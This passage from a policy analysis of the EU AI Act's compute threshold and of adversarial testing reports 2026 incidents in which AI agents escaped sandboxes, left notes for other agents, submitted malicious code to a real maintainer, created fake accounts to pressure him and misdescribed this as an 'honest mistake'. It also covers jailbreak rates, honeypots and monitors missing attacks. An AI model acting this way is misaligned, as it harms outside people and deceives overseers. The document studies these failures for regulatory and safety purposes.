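Many critics want the threshold raised. In November 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that it could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an edge. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times that level. Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that his estimate was at least ten times too high for most of that year's Claude models.

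California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A company with one qualifying model still owes some duties under those laws, but the threshold is a poor way to identify the models themselves. If the EU copied it, the strict class would drop many old and mediocre models, but also some of the world's most capable ones.

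Even a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch assumed that the compute used in the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure, which covers only one company, suggests that the 2027 figure may be too high.

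A regulator could instead use a threshold that rises automatically as models get larger. Epoch, for instance, labels a model "frontier" in its database if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Such a rule would keep the class small, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on competitors' secret plans.

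### Capability, users, companies and perplexity

The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to measure what a model can do. An early draft of California's failed SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, would have included models expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have accounted for efficiency gains, because a model that reached the same ability with less compute would still have counted, but the final bill dropped it.

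Under a capability rule, someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The result also comes late, and a developer who wants to avoid the special duties has no reason to bring out the model's best performance. These problems are manageable if compute remains a first filter, with capability tests for models that come near the compute threshold or perform surprisingly well. The Act already permits this. Its recital on the threshold, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for adding "benchmarks and indicators for model capability" to the threshold.

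The same recital allows thresholds to take account of how many people a model may affect. The Act's criteria for individual designation presume a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers are a sensible guide to harms that grow with reach, such as discrimination or the failure of a service that many firms depend on, but a poor guide to rare catastrophes, which a single customer, such as a terrorist group, could cause. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. A developer also learns how many users it has only after release, and the duties are supposed to apply before then.

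Another approach would impose the duties on companies that spend or earn above some amount, regardless of how much compute they use for any particular model. Such companies would be easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company-level rule could cover distilled models and unreleased prototypes, which are weak points of the present rule. It would miss a small firm that had cheaply distilled a dangerous model, so it would work better as an addition to a model-level rule than as a replacement.

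OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure for limits that developers would agree among themselves, but legislators could use it too. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on text the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

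One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that the score improves when a better method produces a better model from the same number of operations. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it is easy to game and does not account for reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

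OpenAI's data support the first objection. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were almost three years apart. A legal threshold based on perplexity would have treated them as near equals. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because each company divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data. Mowshowitz still thinks every company should publish its scores, since the trend within one family of models is informative. That seems right, but it makes perplexity more useful for helping a regulator spot sudden jumps than for deciding who owes which duties.

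Compute is still the only one of these measures that a developer can know before training begins, which is a good reason to keep it as the first filter. Ansari similarly calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" but insufficient by themselves. The EU's arrangement relies too heavily on the Commission to correct the filter's mistakes.

### What the Commission has done about the threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without a full legislative procedure. In preparation, its Joint Research Centre brought in outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. JRC (2025) lists six reports from them, including one on compute thresholds and others on how to categorise models.

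In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This suggests that the Commission was more willing to adjust the threshold than to reconsider what it is meant to measure. Bertuzzi reported that by April national governments and experts had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

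The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model by individual decision, and the Act's text would not show this. Designation allows the Act to cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which performs far better than its training compute would suggest. If the Commission rarely uses this power, the threshold will in practice determine almost entirely which models are covered.

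### Models that stay inside the developer

A developer might train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never sell it, instead using it to write software, train other models or run experiments. Whether the special duties apply to such a model is disputed, and the break-ins of summer 2026 have made the dispute urgent.

Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions for research. One covers models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market or into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this means the law does not cover tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

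On a plain reading they have a strong case, at least for OpenAI's prototype, which was being tested and was not for sale. The second exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Although OpenAI's agents reached the real world, the company intended to keep them inside a sandbox, and it would be odd if a containment failure turned sandbox testing into real-world testing.

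Those who think the Act does apply can point to Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Another recital exempts a company's own model from the duties if it is used only for internal processes, but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Ansari also cites work by Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions. However, a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. Pistillo's conclusion about systems in regular internal use also does not settle whether the Act covers a prototype under test.

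The Act would be easier to apply to a model already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a small part of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI was offering it in the EU by then, an exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market would not apply, and the company's duty to manage the model's risks could extend to its use of the model in its own laboratory.

The Act's geographic scope is a further obstacle, and would remain one even if the research exclusions disappeared. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market and to systems that it puts into service in the Union. An American company that uses a model only in its American offices does neither, however much compute it used and wherever the victims are. A company-level duty could help by requiring any developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe to report to the EU on its most capable internal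 models too, much as California requires summaries of the risks from internal use. That would require amending the Act, because a new compute threshold would not close the gap.

### Open-weight models

The threshold applies equally to open-weight models, but mistakes about them are harder to correct. If the Commission designates such a model after its release, the designation binds the developer but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

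The rule therefore needs to be most accurate for open-weight models before release, and there is reason to think it will often miss them. Open models have been matching closed ones after a delay, by which time better methods have cut the compute required. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At sixfold yearly gains, a delay of six and a half months cuts the necessary compute by a factor of about 2.6. A developer could then match a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP while staying just under the threshold. This is only an illustration, since a developer that lags in methods would save less compute, but distillation could add to the saving.

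Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the result as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone could do so and publish the result without taking on any of the four duties. The guideline is reasonable for the thousands of firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it means that the original developer's assessment has to cover what the model can do after others have removed its safeguards, since there may be nobody later in the chain who has to assess it.

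A lower compute threshold for open-weight models would catch more of them before release, but it would also burden university groups and small companies whose models pose no unusual danger. A short capability test for models below the threshold would be more precise. The developer would check for the few abilities that matter most, such as help with biological weapons, and take on the full duties only if the model showed them. Ansari cites an argument that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. That is a fair warning about what EU law can achieve alone, because a developer outside Europe can publish a model without offering it there, and anyone can copy it.

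## How adversarial testing is done and what it has found

Training compute can at best identify the models that deserve a closer look. Testing is needed to find out what those models can do, and Article 55 makes it compulsory without describing it. In practice, adversarial testing includes three kinds of test. Ability tests measure the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network. Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it cheats or ignores a limit on where it may go. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attack.

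A model can do well on some tests and badly on others. It may have alarming abilities but good safeguards, or behave well when left alone but be easy to misuse. A developer that published only its best result would therefore mislead readers.

### From a feared attack to a release decision

Cyber offence is a good example to trace from start to finish because OpenAI and several outside testers published detailed results on it in 2026. The European Commission's Code of Practice describes the risk as a model enabling large, sophisticated attacks, either by making them much easier for malicious people to attempt or by greatly increasing their impact.

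A tester begins with a scenario. For example, a small criminal group with modest skills wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The tester lists what the group would have to do and identifies where it would fail today for lack of skill. The tester then tests the model for any missing skill it could supply, and has to imitate the group when drawing out the model's abilities.

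OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 show how adversarial testing can be done. The company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts cyber abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. The model could find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a strongly defended target, given only a broad goal.

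Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they use tasks that stand in for real attacks. One of OpenAI's was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data may have included descriptions of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded far more often on this version than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and got through their defences.

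Testers then try to bring out the model's full capabilities, which is called elicitation. The main methods listed in the Code include more computing time, better tools, tailored prompts and further training. The Code also calls for checking the results for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem weaker than it is. Repeated attempts matter too, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will almost always fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one success. OpenAI measured Astra with the more permissive access it planned to give security professionals, because the default product would have refused some of the work.

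Scoring is easier for hacking than for most risks, since a program can check whether the model reached its target. OpenAI learned from ExploitGym in July that the program should also check how the model got there. Irregular, the contractor involved in Anthropic's testing incidents, scored GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and in 100% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol. The two were nearly equal at evasion, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

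Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts, however, had watched it defeat a hardened browser. Both findings may be correct, because the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". But a regulator who read only one finding would judge Astra's danger differently depending on which one it was.

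Some tests measure what a model does of its own accord, which a high score for ability does not show. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Another test examined what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked an action it tried to take. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer method, and failed if it tried a similar command again or got round the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

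Sol's result indicates that the honeypots can catch a badly behaved model, which makes Astra's score of zero more believable. The score doesn't establish how Astra would behave outside a test.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by sending requests for forbidden cyber help using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply where it would normally refuse. Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many as Sol. The test also exposed a serious weakness in Sol, which was already on sale.

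Even with the better figure, an attacker who tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, has a 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also filters requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% seems to cover only refusals, so it cannot show how often someone would get past all the layers together. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch old weaknesses that return.

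Safeguards can also block people who mean no harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but did not say how often this would happen. That omission matters because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

The tests changed OpenAI's plans. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and it decided to give the most advanced cyber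 abilities only to a small group of testers at first. Some of the slowdown was due to the Hugging Face break-in, which had also led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks.

OpenAI acted when it could not rule the danger out, without waiting to confirm it. This is similar to the burden of proof that supporters of prior approval want to put into law. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the improved safeguards good enough. Another developer with the same results might have gone ahead in August.

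### What testers need from the developer

Testers need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, the tester does not learn whether it could have succeeded. Someone who later finds a jailbreak may discover an ability that the tester never saw.

Visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, helps for a similar reason. A tester can often tell from this text whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because it was refusing or holding back.

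The Code also suggests three signs that a tester is qualified: a relevant doctorate, a recognised test of their own design, or three years' work in the field. Teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, since an expert hacker may be unable to judge a model's advice on biological viruses. The developer must not store or analyse an external evaluator's test runs without permission, because it could use them to prepare its next model for the same questions.

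External evaluators have often had far less time than the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. Charnock and colleagues report that those testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 got a week or less. They argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators saw.

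The same paper, from January 2026, proposes three levels of access to make the Code's word "appropriate" more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without safeguards; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Broad facts about the training data; the model's standing instructions; the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
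| AL2 | Train it further on their own data; see the probability it gives to each possible next token | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings; examine the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

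Deeper access can greatly reduce the number of tries an evaluator needs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With AL2, an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly.

Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1 for external evaluation, so they think a week of testing falls well short, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. They think developers can achieve AL2 now. AL3 is more speculative because, when they wrote, no external evaluator had tried that depth of access on a closed model.

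Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since an attacker would want a version of the model without safeguards. The paper's main solution is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface. Evaluators also need to contain the model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI promised to give its outside testers recommended security controls for riskier work.

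### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before and after their release. It measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences. In April 2026, the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

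The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers planted no weak route for the model to find, so it had to discover its own way in.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* appeared on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

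| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had never seen a model do on its ranges.

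GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. It might still fail sometimes. By the same arithmetic, a model that failed 12 times in a row could have a true success rate of up to 22%. The institute accepts that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, which is right for a test of ability, but ordinary users would not get the same help. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice the intruder and remove it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but began roughly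 where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

Other conditions were less helpful to the models, which had no internet access. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in.

The range's lack of defenders matters most for judging the danger to real companies, because it makes the result poor evidence of how often a model would succeed against a company that was defending itself. Irregular found almost no difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra at evasion, which is presumably most important when someone is watching. Martin reported in late September, before GPT-6.2 Astra existed as a product, that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

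The result is strong evidence of the ability itself, though. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a range may be capable of more. It also thinks they support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition that a model can carry out a new attack given only a broad goal. This confirmation is valuable to a regulator, who would otherwise have only the developer's word. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

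The test's effect on the release is less clear than it was with the first Astra. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. But OpenAI had already restricted the earlier Astra in similar ways, and might have done the same with GPT-6.2 without the institute's result.

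The dates also show why testers need computing power. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would not fit one after another into four working days, a fifth of the Code's 20, so the institute must have run several at once. The model use was cheap, at around $2,000 for the 12 runs if each cost the median amount. Building the range was the slow part, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute can still use the range to compare their speed and cost, but no longer to find out which of them would fail at something harder. A law that named particular tests would go out of date in the same way. The Code avoids this by asking for state-of-the-art methods, but that requires people to keep developing new ones.

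### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone, but much of the worry about biological weapons is about what a person could do with a model's help. Laboratory work also depends on hands-on skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the effect of such help with a randomised trial, the method researchers use to test new medicines.

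Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

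The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this last analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

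The low completion rate is the trial's biggest weakness. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore reasonable evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not prove that they gave no help.

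This result is surprising given written tests alone, in which leading models had already outperformed experts on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

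A trial with human participants is a far more direct measure than exam questions of how much a model helps unskilled people. In 2025, a developer that relied only on exam questions might have greatly overestimated the danger, and a regulator whose approval was required might have blocked the model for the wrong reason.

The setting was in some ways easier than real life, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. But the study may also have underestimated the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models and a determined attacker could practise for longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study. It had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

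Participants also used older models, from the generation of Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and developers have released several stronger generations since. Hong and colleagues, who published in February 2026, six months after the last session, warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The laboratory work alone took about twice the Code's 20 business days, so a developer that wanted such a trial before a release would have to run it on an unfinished version of the model or delay the finished one for months.

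## Whether passing tests shows that a model is safe

One failed test can show that a danger exists. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it can break into at least some such networks, however many other tests it passes. Passed tests can make a danger seem less likely, but they can't rule it out, because a model that has passed a thousand tests might fail the next one. This is a problem for any law that requires proof of safety, since much of a developer's proof would have to consist of passed tests.

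### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that a model fails each trial with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a model passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. Getting it below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

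Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm each failure could do and how many people use the model. At that rate, a service handling 10 million similar requests a day would fail on 10,000 of them. That might be tolerable if the failures were wrong restaurant addresses, but not if they were usable advice on making a weapon.

Testing a model on three million short questions is affordable, but long tasks cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK's hardest simulated network had a median cost of $168, so 3 million tasks at that price would cost about $500 million.

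The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(d × n). Missing nine failures in ten raises the bound from 0.1% to 1%. A search can easily miss failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its own models missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

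### Why real use breaks the assumptions

Failures in real use are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Someone who finds a way past its safeguards can publish the method, and thousands of people can then use it on the same day. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents that found a way out of their sandbox left notes for the others.

The trials are also unrepresentative, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask a model to do. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of including that situation. Adversarial testing can do much better by creating such situations deliberately. But testers can create only the situations they think of, and they need a separate estimate of how often each one occurs. Attackers look for the inputs most likely to work, so the average failure rate is a poor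 guide to what they will achieve.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, it had a team run about 12 assessments in parallel over 24 hours. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the company's safety report on the model, these tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored use inside the company. Testing for the 20 business days in the Code of Practice might have caught more, but ordinary work still put the model in situations that the planned assessments had not.

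### The UK incident of July 2026

Testers seldom see how a model under test treats real people, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found out by accident. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the models it was testing had been acting against people and organisations on the real internet.

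The institute had set the models hacking challenges on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. It reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

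In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched for software that its target might use, and chose a project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm.

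The tests were partly at fault. In some challenges, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the route to the solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that route in seven of the ten affected runs. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

The model's notes called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have believed they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know how far this was true.

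### Replaying the incident

In October, AISI published a study that tested this explanation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited that summary, replacing misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and then adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the live internet.

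The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated realistic responses to its commands, so nothing it did could reach the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. Separately, they asked the tested model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and against the rules, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as part of the attack. Only an added section that explicitly told it not to attack made much difference to its behavior, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

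Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where their answers to the researchers indicated that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the rest.

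Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Every invalid reason the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was fake, and the model gave more of them as its attack went on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

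A regulator should give little weight to tests that only check a model's answers about what it would do, because Mythos 5 could have passed such a test and then attacked. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed the attack because the model had reasoned that the attack was acceptable.

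Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. The company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic judged the worst run about as serious as the earlier case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, although this time the model had begun with permitted methods.

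### Eight models in 100 simulated challenges

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped short of that, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
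|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

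Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. But the researchers ran each scenario three times. If repeats of a scenario usually end the same way, the 300 runs amount to closer to 100 independent trials, which would raise the upper bound to about 3%.

Anyone who had relied on OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked a decoy, would have had little reason to expect its attacks in AISI's tests. In 89% of AISI's runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Both sets of results can be accurate because the tests tempted the model in different ways.

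Mythos 5.1 did much worse in Anthropic's simulations than in AISI's. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of the model's runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's and AISI's figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable. But if a law required a rate of harmful behaviour below 1% and did not specify the test, Mythos 5.1 could pass on AISI's results and fail badly on Anthropic's.

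### Weak elicitation and later gains

A model may pass because the tester gave it too little opportunity to fail. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text it could handle before reaching the planned number of turns. The researchers think its 8% could have been higher in longer tests. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into practical obstacles and might have failed with an easier target.

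The AI Security Institute has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how capable the agent appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. It is good practice to raise the limit until scores level off and to report where testing stopped. Even then, a method that nobody has tried could produce higher scores.

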